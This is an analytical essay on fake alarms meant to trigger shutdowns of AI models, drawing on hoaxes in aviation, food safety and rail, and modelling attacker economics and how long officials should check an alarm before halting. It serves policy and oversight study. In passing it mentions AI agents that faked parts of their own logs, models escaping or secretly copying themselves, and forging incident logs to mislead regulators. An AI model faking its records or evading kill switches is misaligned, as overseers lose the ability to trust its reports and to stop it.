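In the last two weeks of October 2024, people sent more than 500 bomb threats to Indian airlines and airports. By 14 November, the total for the year had reached 999, nearly ten times as many as in all of 2023, and every one was a false alarm (Aviación al Día, 2024). Official figures show that airlines alone received 13 hoax threats in 2022, 71 in 2023 and 728 in 2024 (WebJosh, 2025). Three airlines, IndiGo, Air India and Vistara, received three-quarters of the 2024 threats, according to figures submitted to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament.

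Hoax bomb threats against Indian aviation in 2024 cost almost nothing to send. That year, 611 came through posts on X, 281 by email and 45 by phone, according to The Week's *2024 saw highest-ever hoax bomb threats against Indian aviation max through X* (2025). The threats targeted more than 600 flights and caused airlines operational and financial harm that The Week called "major". Police arrested 13 people in connection with hoaxes that year.

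At each Indian airport, a Bomb Threat Assessment Committee decides how to respond to a threat. During the October wave, the aviation security regulator began requiring these committees to consider where a threat came from, how credible its source is and whether it is specific, according to Shukla, in *Centre issues new guidelines to handle bomb threats on flights; details*. Committee members can also meet by video, the government told the Parliament of India, so they need not gather at the airport before deciding.

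This is the clearest of the five cases in which officials tightened their checks while an attack was under way. The new checks are quick, so they don't make it much harder to act on a real emergency. A committee can see within minutes that an anonymous account has posted the same threat against a dozen flights.

The number of threats fell soon afterwards. Airlines and airports recorded 51 in November, and airlines received only 24 between 1 January and 25 March 2025. The new rules may partly explain the fall, since hoaxers get little satisfaction from a threat that no longer delays a flight. But the arrests may also have frightened others off, and copycats may have lost interest. The figures cover only threats received, not how many flights the committees let go ahead under the new rules.

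Under the revised plan, staff first check whether a flight is carrying politicians, diplomats, celebrities or other prominent people who may have been threatened. If they find one, they promptly activate all security protocols, according to The Pioneer's *Bomb Threat Assessment Committee set up*. Someone who knew which flight a minister had booked could therefore still disrupt it with an anonymous post. Committees used to hoaxes could also dismiss a real warning, and a patient attacker might want them to.

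### Drone sightings at Copenhagen Airport

On the evening of 22 September 2025, people reported drones over Copenhagen Airport, and all take-offs and landings stopped for nearly four hours (Reuters, *Copenhagen, Oslo airports reopen after hours-long disruption*, 2025). Oslo's airport also closed that night over a reported drone, and the two closures affected an estimated 20,000 passengers. Over the next few days, similar sightings closed the Danish airports of Billund and Aalborg (Szymański, *Drones over Denmark*, 2025).

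The day after the closure, Danish police were confident that a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over the airport, according to the Associated Press' *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). TimesLIVE's *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say* (2025) reported that they thought "a capable operator" was showing off. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incidents the most serious hybrid attacks on Danish infrastructure so far but did not say who was responsible. Denmark banned civilian drone flights nationwide, Germany sent a frigate to the Baltic, and France sent 35 personnel with anti-drone equipment.

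Nine months later, police closed the case without identifying a suspect. They could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been drones at the airport, according to *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026).

Early checks by outsiders had supported the first account. The fact-checking service of Europe's public broadcasters consulted an aviation expert, worked out where people had filmed the videos and concluded in *Drone sightings close Copenhagen and Oslo airports* (EBU) that they showed drones near Copenhagen Airport. Sceptics thought many of the sightings were mistakes. One told the trade news site DroneXL (2025) that people often report bright stars, satellites and distant planes as drones, and had done so in earlier waves of sightings in Germany and the United States.

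Some of the Danish reports may have been right. In June 2026, the Danish armed forces concluded from soldiers' observations and technical information that drones had flown over military sites several times in September 2025. That finding does not show what people saw at Copenhagen Airport, and the military left the police to find out who was responsible. EBU found only official statements to support the Oslo sighting.

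Russia denied any involvement in Denmark, and investigators have not published evidence that contradicts the denial. The suspicion was still reasonable, because about two dozen drones had crossed into Poland on 9 September, which Poland blamed on Russia, and Denmark was about to host a European Union summit. In 2026 the justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, cited this context in defending the authorities' response. He added that an adversary in hybrid warfare does not reveal itself, so some cases may never be resolved.

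If there were no drones at Copenhagen, Denmark lost an evening of flights without anyone attacking it. Officials who expect an attack may interpret ambiguous evidence as a sign of one, and a hostile state can then benefit without having to act.

### The five cases compared

| Case | What was false or uncertain? | What did it cost the person responsible? | What stopped, and for how long? | What did investigators find? | What changed afterwards? |
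|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish railways, 2023 | A stop signal with no proof of its sender | About $30 of equipment, and arrest for two suspects | More than 20 trains near Szczecin for about two and a half hours; six trains in the east | Police found radio equipment on two men within hours of the second incident | No clear record of a new rule |
| Triton, 2017 | No alarm was faked; attackers corrupted the safety controllers | Skilled work and an unknown software bug | Part of a refinery, for an unclear period | The shutdown prompted an investigation that uncovered the malware | A security alert to the manufacturer's customers |
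| Chilean grapes, 1989 | Anonymous threats; the origin of the cyanide in two grapes | Three phone calls | Most Chilean fruit for a weekend, then all of it for five days | Cyanide in two grapes, but no culprit | Extra inspections until mid-April |
| Indian airlines, 2024 | Hundreds of bomb threats | A post or an email; 13 arrests | Disruption across more than 600 threatened flights | No bombs | Committees must weigh the source and can meet by video |
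| Copenhagen Airport, 2025 | Sightings of drones that police could not confirm | Possibly nothing, if nobody flew a drone | All flights for nearly four hours | No proof of drones and no suspects | A temporary ban on civilian drones |

The cheapest fakes mostly caused short stops. A train or an airport can return to service within hours, and the Polish and Danish stops ended long before anyone knew who was responsible. The import halts lasted longer because the goods were already spread across ships, warehouses and shops, and nobody could examine them all. An AI model with customers in many countries is more like the fruit trade than a train in this respect, so a regulator may be slow to let it return to service.

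### Where the comparison with AI holds

In every case, stopping was the default safe choice when the situation was unclear. Polish trains brake before anyone checks who sent the signal, and the Saudi controllers shut the process down when they could no longer verify their own code. Young stopped the fruit although he doubted that doing so was right. OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows the same logic.

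This is usually sensible when a stop does little harm and a missed emergency could kill people. An attacker exploits the fact that a stop does little harm to the person who orders it but may do a lot to others. Chile's growers bore the losses from the FDA's caution. An official who suspended a widely used model might be as well protected from lawsuits as the FDA was.

An attacker could also provoke some AI halts with little effort. Forging a log takes more skill than making a phone call, but much less than Triton did. The Chilean case suggests that the attacker may not need to convince the first officials who see the warning. The State Department thought both calls were hoaxes, but each still led another agency to act, and the second led to the inspections that found the grapes. An AI agency that received a doubtful warning might likewise order extra tests of a model, and almost any advanced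 model will do something worrying if testers look hard enough. The agency could then halt the model over a finding that it would have ignored before the warning.

Halts can also spread from one country to another. Canada and several other countries stopped buying Chilean fruit after the US announcement, without finding any poisoned fruit themselves. Foreign regulators might likewise suspend an American model after the US government did, especially if they couldn't see the evidence and assumed that US officials had seen something worse. An attacker could then halt the model in several countries by deceiving only one government.

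### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference from AI alarms is what investigators can inspect. Railway staff can look at the track, police can search a plane, and a chemist can test a grape for cyanide, so they can all check physical evidence. Engineers can check some AI alarms by searching their records.

But many warnings about AI concern what a model would do in the future, which nobody can inspect directly. Even if a model behaves well in a thousand test situations, the alarm may be about one that hasn't been tested. No test like the strip of paper that turns blue can tell an official whether a model intends to deceive its operators.

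This difference is smaller than it looks, because physical evidence did not settle the hardest cases. Chemists found cyanide in the grapes, but 37 years later nobody has explained how it got there. Danish police had videos and witnesses, but after nine months they still could not say whether there had been drones. An attacker can create lasting doubt wherever investigators can see an effect but cannot trace its cause, even when no model's hidden intentions are involved.

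Officials in these other fields also had far more experience of false alarms. India's aviation authorities had seen 999 threats in less than a year without finding a bomb. If the threats were independent, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such threats are real, which is a solid reason to treat the next anonymous post calmly. An AI agency that had seen five false alarms and no real ones could conclude, with the same confidence, only that fewer than about 45% were real. Even the aviation figure would mislead officials if a real bomber behaved differently from people who send hoaxes, but they would still know what an ordinary hoax looks like.

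AI models also differ from these other systems in how they can be restarted. The FDA could release Chilean fruit crate by crate, and an airport can clear one plane while it searches another. But every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a hidden flaw in one copy is in all of them. Officials cannot test 5% of the copies and release the rest on that basis. They can still restore a model to some users before others, as the US government did with Mythos 5. This limits the harm a flaw could do, but it does not show whether the flaw exists.

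Chile and the United States could also negotiate over what share of the fruit to inspect, and they agreed on a number within five days. No comparable measure exists for an AI model suspected of pursuing its own goals. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks could provide one for weaknesses in safeguards. If a model were accused of deception, the developer and the government would first have to agree on what to test, and the model could stay off while they argued.

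## Who would gain from a fake AI alarm?

The anonymous caller who halted Chile's fruit exports claimed to be acting for Chilean workers. About 25,000 of them then lost their jobs, so if he was honest about his motive, he gained very little despite doing great damage.

Someone who faked an AI emergency would gain less than the victim lost. The difference would be small for a state at war with the victim and large for a company that only wanted a competitor's customers.

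### The attacker's sum

An attacker can estimate how much damage to expect from a fake by multiplying three numbers:

*expected damage = chance of a halt × damage per day × days halted*

He then has to compare whatever he gains from that damage with the cost of the fake and the risk of exposure.

In an invented example, a fake alarm costs $2 million to prepare and has a 5% chance of causing a halt. The halt lasts 18 days, as the restrictions on Fable 5 did, and does $100 million of damage a day. The expected damage is $90 million, or 45 times the cost of the fake. If the service can restart after one day, the expected damage falls to $5 million.

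A faster restart also means the fake has to be more convincing. With an 18-day halt, the expected damage covers the cost of the fake if the chance of success is about one in 900, but with a one-day halt the chance has to be at least one in 50. Officials can therefore make fakes less attractive by ending false halts sooner, even if they cannot recognise every fake.

The damage per day varies. It may grow as unsorted referrals pile up in hospitals, or shrink as customers switch to another model. The attacker can also choose the date, and a one-day halt during a military crisis might be worth more to him than an 18-day halt at an ordinary time.

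The risk of exposure can change the result. Suppose the attacker in the example has a 10% chance of being caught, and the victim's retaliation would cost him $1 billion. His expected cost from retaliation is then $100 million, more than the damage he expects to cause. Repeated attempts don't solve this problem. Twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of causing at least one halt, but an 88% chance of exposing him at least once.

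### Hostile states

In a conflict, a state might count nearly all of its enemy's losses as a gain, but it would also have many ways to cause them besides a fake alarm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists ways a government could disable a rival's AI project, in order of escalation. The list starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model's weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade its training. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply come next, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

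Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, much as nuclear powers deter each other from attacking. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Their list does not include induced shutdowns. Covert sabotage is the closest alternative, and it is easier for the attacker to hide. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a developer may blame a disappointing model on bad luck. A fake alarm works only if people notice it, and some of them will investigate.

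Covert sabotage mainly delays a future model, while an induced shutdown can take away a service that people already use. A government that fears its rival's next model would probably prefer sabotage, but one that wants to disrupt hospitals and payments during a crisis might prefer a shutdown.

Better security at AI companies could make fakes more attractive relative to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions whether mutual threats of sabotage would remain stable. Such threats require security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage an AI project. If companies improved their security beyond that point, a hostile state could still send a forged log to a regulator, but it would find it harder to learn what a genuine log looks like.

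Mutual deterrence could also give a third country a way to trigger an attack. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state should expect to lose its AI project if any rival *believes* the project poses an unacceptable risk. A third country could forge evidence that one power was about to lose control of its AI, and leave another power to attack the project. Such an attack could do far more damage than the suspension of a service.

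Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and clear communication about each step of escalation, partly to stop states from misreading each other. Inspectors could help expose a forgery by comparing it with what they find at the site. They also mention joint off-switches that would let several states disable a project together. These would reduce the need for sabotage, but they would also give an attacker more officials to deceive.

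### Commercial rivals

A competitor would gain only from the customers who switched to its product. In the invented example, a rival that earned two cents for every dollar of damage would expect to make $1.8 million from the 18-day halt, less than the $2 million that the fake alarm cost. A rival would do better with a cheap warning about a real but minor flaw.

There is no public evidence that any AI company has faked an alarm about a competitor, and Amazon's warning in June was about a real finding. But pharmaceutical companies have used safety complaints to delay competing products, a practice researchers have studied in detail.

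In the United States, anyone can file a "citizen petition" to raise concerns about a drug the FDA is considering for approval. Makers of brand-name drugs have filed most of the petitions against generics, the cheaper versions that threaten their sales. The petitioners typically ask for more tests or question whether the body absorbs the generic at the same rate as the original.

*Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (Carrier, 2018) reports that the FDA denied 92% of such petitions filed between 2011 and 2015, and 98% of those filed within six months of the expiry of a patent or other exclusive right.

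A brand-name drug company can profit from a petition even if the FDA rejects it. Delaying a generic by a few months can bring the company hundreds of millions of dollars in extra revenue, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017). The FDA has to address the merits of every petition, and many contain detailed scientific analysis that several departments must review.

In February 2017, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, filed its first complaint about this practice. It alleged that the drug company ViroPharma had sent the FDA 24 petitions and 22 other filings about one drug for a life-threatening gastrointestinal infection. According to the complaint, the filings contained no supporting clinical data, and the resulting delay cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

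It is less clear how often petitions cause a delay. The FDA reported only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015. Carrier objects that the FDA does not count a delay if it answers the petition within the legal time limit, even if it would have approved the generic drug sooner without the petition.

In 2007, Congress tried to stop the abuse by requiring companies to certify that they had not deliberately delayed filing their petitions, and by letting the FDA postpone an approval only when necessary to protect public health. Congress also gave the FDA 180 days to answer, and later cut this to 150. Carrier reports that the number of petitions rose anyway. By the 2023 fiscal year, the FDA received only four petitions of this type while approving 782 generics, but it is unclear how much the law contributed to the low number of petitions.

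The 2007 law also let the FDA reject a petition without a full review, but only if the petition's main purpose was delay and it raised no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face. As of 2018, the FDA had never used this power. The FDA can't tell a sender's motive from the petition itself, and even a weak petition can sound plausible at first. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with an exaggerated warning sign.

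The comparison with AI is closest when a model needs permission to operate. A generic drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so its competitor benefits from each day the agency delays. An AI model already in use usually stays on while officials decide, so a rival might gain more by objecting to a launch or restart than by trying to cause a halt. During the 18 days when Fable 5 was restricted, for example, a single phone call raising a new complaint about its safeguards might have prolonged the talks.

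An AI company would also take a risk that a drug company does not. Leading models share many weaknesses, as Anthropic's tests of Amazon's finding suggested. If a company persuaded officials to halt a rival's model over a shared weakness, those officials might halt the company's own model next.

### Saboteurs and campaigners

Some attackers want disruption and don't need to profit from it. The false stop signals in Poland and the hoax bomb threats in India cost almost nothing to send. Such attackers may think even a tiny chance of success is worthwhile, and the main deterrent is the risk of arrest. But an anonymous stranger would struggle to persuade an official to shut down a major AI model.

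A disgruntled employee would have a much better chance, because he would know what the company's records look like and officials would have good reason to listen to an apparent whistleblower. A speculator who had bet against the company's shares might not need a halt, since a few hours of alarming headlines could be enough to lower the price.

Campaign groups that want to stop AI development would benefit from the halt itself. There is no public evidence that any such group has faked an AI incident. A group caught faking one could lose the credibility it needs to influence lawmakers. Campaigners also have little need for fakes, because they can cite real events such as the Hugging Face breach.

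A sincere campaign group could spread a fake made by someone else. A hostile state might send a forged log to campaigners who already expected such an incident, and let them take it to officials and journalists. If the forgery were discovered, the group would probably get much of the blame. Someone could also plant a fake just to discredit the group.

### Why an attacker might not bother

A capable attacker has easier options than an induced shutdown. If a state's hackers can disable a data centre's cooling system, they don't need to convince anyone. A fake alarm has to convince engineers, officials and perhaps intelligence agencies, and one sceptical person can make it fail. Some of the cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe also leave few obvious signs of intrusion and would cause little diplomatic trouble.

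This objection is strong for states that can already break into the systems they want to stop. The main advantage of an induced shutdown is that the operator can't end it alone. After a cyberattack, a company can restart its service once it has made repairs. Anthropic had a working model in June and still had to wait for the government's permission. Attackers who have no way into a data centre can also use a forged report.

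Governments may also be too reluctant to halt AI for the attack to work. A minister who shuts down a popular model will face complaints from the hospitals and businesses that depend on it. The United States still has no law designed for such an order, and the European procedure takes weeks. An AI agency might be as sceptical of a warning as the State Department was of the caller in the fruit scare.

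The June suspension shows that a government can overcome this reluctance within about a day, at least when the warning comes from a well-known company. A stranger's chance of success could be far below the 5% in the invented example. A much lower chance would still cover the cost of the fake there, but it might not justify the risk of exposure.

For a state, that risk is probably the strongest deterrent. Nobody has identified the fruit caller, which might encourage an attacker, but Polish police arrested two suspects in the railway case within hours. A government might also retaliate on suspicion alone. If it thought a foreign power had tricked it into shutting down hospitals' AI systems, it might see the shutdown as preparation for a larger attack.

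The attacker may also depend on the model it wants to stop. A state whose companies and public services used an American model would suffer from its suspension too. That risk would deter some governments, but not those that rely on their own models or have no access to American ones. A dependent state could prepare fallbacks, although investigators might later notice that its institutions had switched systems just before the alarm.

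These objections make an induced shutdown a poor choice for most powerful states in peacetime. It makes more sense for an attacker who cannot break into the target, or who needs a service off at a particular moment and cares little about what happens afterwards. No case has been confirmed, which fits the sceptical view, although a shutdown caused by a successful fake might look like an honest mistake.

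### Teaching officials to ignore alarms

A fake alarm that fails to cause a halt could still help someone who wants officials to ignore a real emergency later, because every exposed fake would give officials another reason to doubt the next alarm. That person might be planning an attack with AI agents or hiding their own dangerous AI project.

Airline pilots have experienced something similar by accident. In March 2024, a "pull up!" alarm went off in an American Airlines Boeing 777 over Pakistan, although the plane was at 32,000 feet, far above any mountain, according to Tong and Churchill (2024), in *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*. The cause was spoofing, the transmission of fake satellite-navigation signals. Armed forces use it to mislead drones and missiles, but it can also give passenger planes a false position and set off their terrain warnings.

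GPS spoofing affected about 41,000 flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024, according to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). OPSGROUP, an association for people who work in international flight operations, gathered 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials to study the problem. They found that false terrain warnings had become so common that crews were suspicious of them and reacted late. They feared that crews would also take genuine warnings less seriously. OPSGROUP reported in *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* that many crews were switching the warning system off.

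Satellite-navigation interference was still affecting about 900 flights a day in April 2026, according to an estimate Hunt quotes in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*. She also quotes US Federal Aviation Administration guidance on pilots' trust in cockpit systems: "Once trust in these systems is lost, it can be difficult to regain."

Airlines can't just ignore the warnings either. In August 2025, one plane stayed on the ground for a week after a false alert, according to the RNT Foundation's *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again* (2025).

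This is good evidence that repeated false alarms reduce trust, but it doesn't show how often pilots would ignore a real one. The evidence comes mainly from crew reports and a survey in which about 70% of nearly 2,000 respondents had very high or extreme safety concerns. The president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt that he feared pilots would become desensitised, but also that passengers need not worry about their safety. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) also stresses in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) that affected planes remain fully controllable.

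OPSGROUP found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civilian plane. The loss of trust was a side effect of military operations. Someone who wanted AI officials to ignore a real warning could erode their trust more efficiently by making fakes that resemble it.

Suppose an AI agency receives eight serious alarms a year, two of them real. An official who knows nothing else about a new alarm would give it a 25% chance of being real. If an attacker adds 12 convincing fakes and officials later discover them, only two alarms in 20 are real, and the chance falls to 10%. An official who orders a halt only when the chance is at least 20% would now ignore a real alarm unless she had other evidence. The attacker would therefore want people to discover the fakes and would only need to hide his own role.

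The attack would fail if officials could easily tell the fakes from real alarms. If the fakes all came from anonymous accounts, officials could apply stricter standards to alarms from such accounts, as India's airport committees did, and still trust a developer's own monitoring. The attacker would therefore have to imitate several sources, which would take more work and give investigators more chances to catch him.

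### Dismissing a real incident as a fake

Once people expect fake AI alarms, a developer could claim that a real one is fake. If its model had escaped, for example, the developer might say that a foreign intelligence service had forged the logs. A government could say the same if its military AI caused an accident. Neither would need to have faked an alarm itself, because other people's fakes would make the excuse plausible.

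The "liar's dividend" is the benefit someone gains by falsely claiming that real information is fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether American politicians could gain it by calling true stories about themselves fake. They ran five preregistered online survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 adults in total.

Each participant watched a video of a real scandal or read about one, in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the researchers then randomly chose whether the participant saw no response from the politician or a statement that the story was fake. One version emphasised how hard it had become to know what was true, while the other blamed political opponents. The researchers wrote both versions themselves and told participants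 so afterwards.

Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Among those who had read about the scandal, the statement about uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations, and the statement blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of readers opposed the politician when he said nothing, compared with 32% to 34% when he called the story fake. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

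Only one of four comparisons showed a clear gain from calling a video fake, for the statement that blamed opponents in November 2022. Evidence of an AI incident, however, is likely to be written, such as logs, transcripts and messages between agents. If officials and the public react to this evidence as participants reacted to written reports, a false denial could be fairly effective.

However, the experiments give little reason to think that the fear of fakes has made lying more effective. In the remaining experiment, claiming that the story was misinformation earned more support than apologising, but not significantly more than simply denying it. A developer might therefore do almost as well by saying that the escape never happened.

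It is also unclear whether participants believed the politicians. Most of the experiments that measured belief in the scandal found no clear change when the politician called it fake rather than staying silent. In the last one, which used a more direct question, the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. Some people may have supported him for other reasons, such as enjoying seeing him fight back.

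An AI official would have more information than these participants, who read a brief story and one response. She could question engineers and might be able to demand records. She would also be deciding whether to halt a model, not whether to support a politician. But officials answer to the public, and a company that won public sympathy could make a justified halt harder to order or maintain.

How much a developer would gain from dismissing a warning as fake depends on the rule that triggers a pause or shutdown. Raising doubts would not prevent a pause under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, but it could persuade the Secretary to wait under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. To support its claim, the developer could cite the Hugging Face case, in which some of the agents faked parts of their own logs.

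In another experiment, the three researchers found that fact-checking could eliminate the politicians' gains. To check claims about an AI incident, fact-checkers would need records that the developer could not alter.

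## How long should officials check an alarm before halting?

An official who can't tell whether an alarm is real can keep checking, but a real emergency may become irreversible in the meantime.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that must approve each request in a research job before a model produces any output. It can stop a job within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. With a system this fast, officials would spend nearly all the time between an alarm and a halt deciding whether to stop the job.

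How long officials should check an alarm depends on how often real and false alarms arrive, how much harm a halt does and how fast an emergency gets worse. Nobody has measured these things for AI, so every figure in the model below is invented and separate from those in the attacker's calculation.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Suppose a country has 0.02 real AI emergencies a year, or one every 50 years. Its officials run a first check on every alarm, and the check accepts 95% of the real ones, or 0.019 a year. Honest mistakes, such as misread logs, cause one false alarm a year. The check accepts 1% of these, which adds 0.01 accepted alarms a year.

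Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted alarm is real. In this case, it means dividing the accepted real alarms by all the accepted alarms:

*0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.01) = 66%*

Now suppose an attacker sends a fake every two years, or 0.5 a year. He designs his fakes to get through, so half of them pass:

*0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.01 + 0.25) = 7%*

The check still catches honest mistakes as well as it did before, and it would still score 99% if tested on ordinary false alarms. But about 93% of the alarms it accepts are now false.

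### Why officials might obey an alarm they doubt

Whether an official should ignore an alarm with a 7% chance of being real depends on how much harm would come from ignoring a real alarm and how much from halting for a fake one.

If a halt costs $10 billion and prevents a loss of $1 trillion when the emergency is real, it pays whenever the chance of a real emergency is above the halting threshold:

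*$10 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 1%*

If an alarm has a 7% chance of being real, a halt costs $10 billion and prevents an expected loss of about $68 billion. The official would therefore be rational to halt even if she believes the alarm is probably fake. Fake alarms that pass the check would cost the country $2.5 billion a year, but ignoring every alarm would cost it $19 billion a year in real emergencies.

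An attacker in this example succeeds if he keeps the official from becoming 99% sure that his forgery is false, even if he never convinces her that it is genuine.

The threshold rises with the harm a halt causes. The official in the earlier example, who halted only when the chance was at least 20%, would be right if a halt caused a fifth as much harm as it prevented.

Earthquake warning systems face the same choice, and they have no time for a person to approve an alert. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) considers a hypothetical system that has an earthquake's exact size and location as soon as the earthquake begins. Even this system would often be wrong, because shaking at any one place typically differs from the forecast by about a factor of two.

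In a simulation of 10 million earthquakes across California, users got an alert whenever they were more likely than not to experience very strong shaking. Among the cases where a user either got an alert or needed one, 63% were missed alerts and only 25% were correct ones. Users who could tolerate false alerts did best by asking for alerts at much weaker expected shaking. They got many false alerts, but fewer damaging earthquakes came without a warning.

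A false earthquake alert usually costs far less than halting an AI model, but the threshold depends only on how the cost of acting compares with the loss it prevents. The more important difference is that the simulation did not include faked earthquake signals.

Minson and colleagues also devised a measure of how much a warning system saves. *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning*, a review of research in the field, gives a formula that can be written as:

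*share of losses avoided = (1 − (f + 1) ÷ r) ÷ (m + 1)*

Here *f* is the number of false alerts for each correct one, *m* is the number of missed alerts for each correct one, and *r* is the cost of the damage divided by the cost of acting, which is 100 in the invented AI example. Halting on every accepted alarm avoids 94% of the losses without the attacker and 81% with him, even though most of the halts then respond to false alarms.

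### When is a further check worth the delay?

Suppose the official can order a further check that only 10% of fakes would pass, instead of 50%. For simplicity, assume it accepts all the real emergencies and honest mistakes that passed the first check. Accepted fakes fall from 0.25 to 0.05 a year, which saves $2 billion a year. The chance that an accepted alarm is real rises from 7% to 24%.

The further check also delays the halt in every real emergency. If the emergency becomes irreversible during the check, the halt comes too late to prevent the $1 trillion loss. With 0.019 accepted real alarms a year, the delay costs $19 billion a year times the chance that this happens. The check therefore pays while that chance is below about 10.5%:

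*$2 billion ÷ $19 billion = 10.5%*

A check that sometimes dismissed real emergencies would have to be faster. If it wrongly dismissed 5% of them, it would be worth running only while the chance of irreversible harm was below about 6%.

Suppose that half of real emergencies become irreversible within three days, at a steady rate. The chance that a real emergency has become irreversible then reaches the 10.5% limit after about 12 hours, so a longer check would do more harm than it prevented. If half became irreversible within a month instead, the check could last almost five days.

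In the hypothetical case of the forged log, the company's engineers needed two days to search their records. At the faster rate, 37% of real emergencies would become irreversible in that time. Waiting that long for every accepted alarm would cost $7 billion a year, while the fakes cost only $2.5 billion. Under these figures, the official who suspended the model on Friday night would have made the right decision, even though the log was forged.

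### How evidence accumulates

The further check above takes a fixed time and gives a single answer, but investigators usually receive evidence piece by piece and can stop once they have enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for deciding when to stop, called the sequential probability ratio test. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) is the classic account of it.

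For each new piece of evidence, investigators estimate how likely it would be in a real emergency and in a false alarm. They divide the first number by the second, take the logarithm and add the result to a running total. The total rises if the evidence is more likely in a real emergency and falls if it is more likely in a false alarm. The investigators halt the system if the total reaches an upper bound and dismiss the alarm if it reaches a lower one. Otherwise, they keep gathering evidence.

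The bounds depend on how many mistakes officials will accept. If α is the share of false alarms that lead to a halt and β is the share of real emergencies that investigators dismiss, the bounds are approximately:

*upper bound = ln((1 − β) ÷ α)*

*lower bound = ln(β ÷ (1 − α))*

These use natural logarithms, so the total is in nats, a unit of information. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72. If an emergency is as likely as not, one nat in favour of it raises the odds to 2.72 to 1, or a 73% chance.

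Suppose officials are willing to halt for 1% of false alarms and miss 5% of real emergencies. The upper bound is then about 4.6 nats. If a real emergency produces an average of 0.5 nats of evidence an hour, the total takes roughly nine hours to reach the bound.

Cutting false halts tenfold, to 0.1% of false alarms, raises the bound by 2.3 nats and adds about 4.6 hours. The next tenfold cut adds another 4.6 hours. Extra accuracy therefore takes little more time, as long as useful evidence keeps arriving at the same rate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs less evidence on average, provided the pieces of evidence are independent.

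In the invented example, the best length for a check is about four hours, after which further checking costs more than it saves. At 0.5 nats an hour, the share of fakes that pass falls by about 39% every hour. The first hour saves almost $1 billion a year, but later hours save less because fewer fakes remain. Each hour of checking costs about $180 million a year if half of real emergencies become irreversible within three days.

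If emergencies developed ten times more slowly, officials should check for about eight and a half hours, only about twice as long. If half of all emergencies became irreversible within ten hours, even a short check would do more harm than good.

The rate of evidence is probably the hardest of these figures to estimate. An engineer might gain several nats in a minute by noticing that a log names a server the company never owned, while other investigators might work all night and learn almost nothing.

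### What a deadline changes

Wald's bounds stay fixed however long the investigation takes. Frazier and Yu showed in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that the bounds should change over time if the chance to act might disappear. In their model, an observer must decide which of two explanations is true. The observer incurs a small penalty for waiting, a larger one for a wrong answer, and another if an unpredictable deadline arrives first.

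Frazier and Yu proved that, for a large class of deadlines, an observer should demand less evidence as time passes. The upper and lower bounds for deciding move closer together until they meet. An official who would halt only at 90% certainty in the first hour should therefore accept less certainty later.

In their model, both kinds of wrong answer are equally bad, so the bounds meet in the middle. By the same reasoning, the bounds in the invented example would meet at the 1% halting threshold. When the official runs out of time to check, she should halt on any alarm with more than a 1% chance of being real.

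Frazier and Yu assumed that the deadline didn't depend on which explanation was true. With AI alarms it does, because only a real emergency can become irreversible. Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2025), in *Grab It Before It's Gone*, studied a similar problem, in which an employer interviews a candidate who may accept another job, and a strong candidate is likely to do so sooner than a weak one.

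In their model, the only early decision the employer should make is to hire, since rejecting someone early normally gains nothing. Officials could likewise keep a doubtful alarm open until the deadline, because new evidence might still support it. In practice, they would have to weigh this against the staff time the alarm takes.

The lack of a disaster can also be evidence that an alarm is false. Suppose half of real emergencies of a certain kind would cause visible damage within a day. If a day passes without visible damage, the odds that the alarm is real fall by half, which is about 0.7 nats of evidence. An attacker can avoid this by faking an emergency that officials wouldn't expect to cause visible damage for weeks, such as a model secretly copying itself.

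A fixed deadline known in advance creates a different problem. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) considers tests designed to detect a real effect by a set time while limiting false detections. In one standard case, where the measurements follow a bell curve and their average may have shifted, the best test never reports a detection before the deadline. Finishing early has no added value under this goal, so the test uses all the available evidence.

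A rule that only requires officials to decide by midnight could lead them to wait until midnight even in a clear emergency. It would also reveal to an attacker how long a fake warning has to go undetected, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does. Officials who want to halt faster in clear cases have to consider the harm from each hour of delay.

### When more evidence doesn't help

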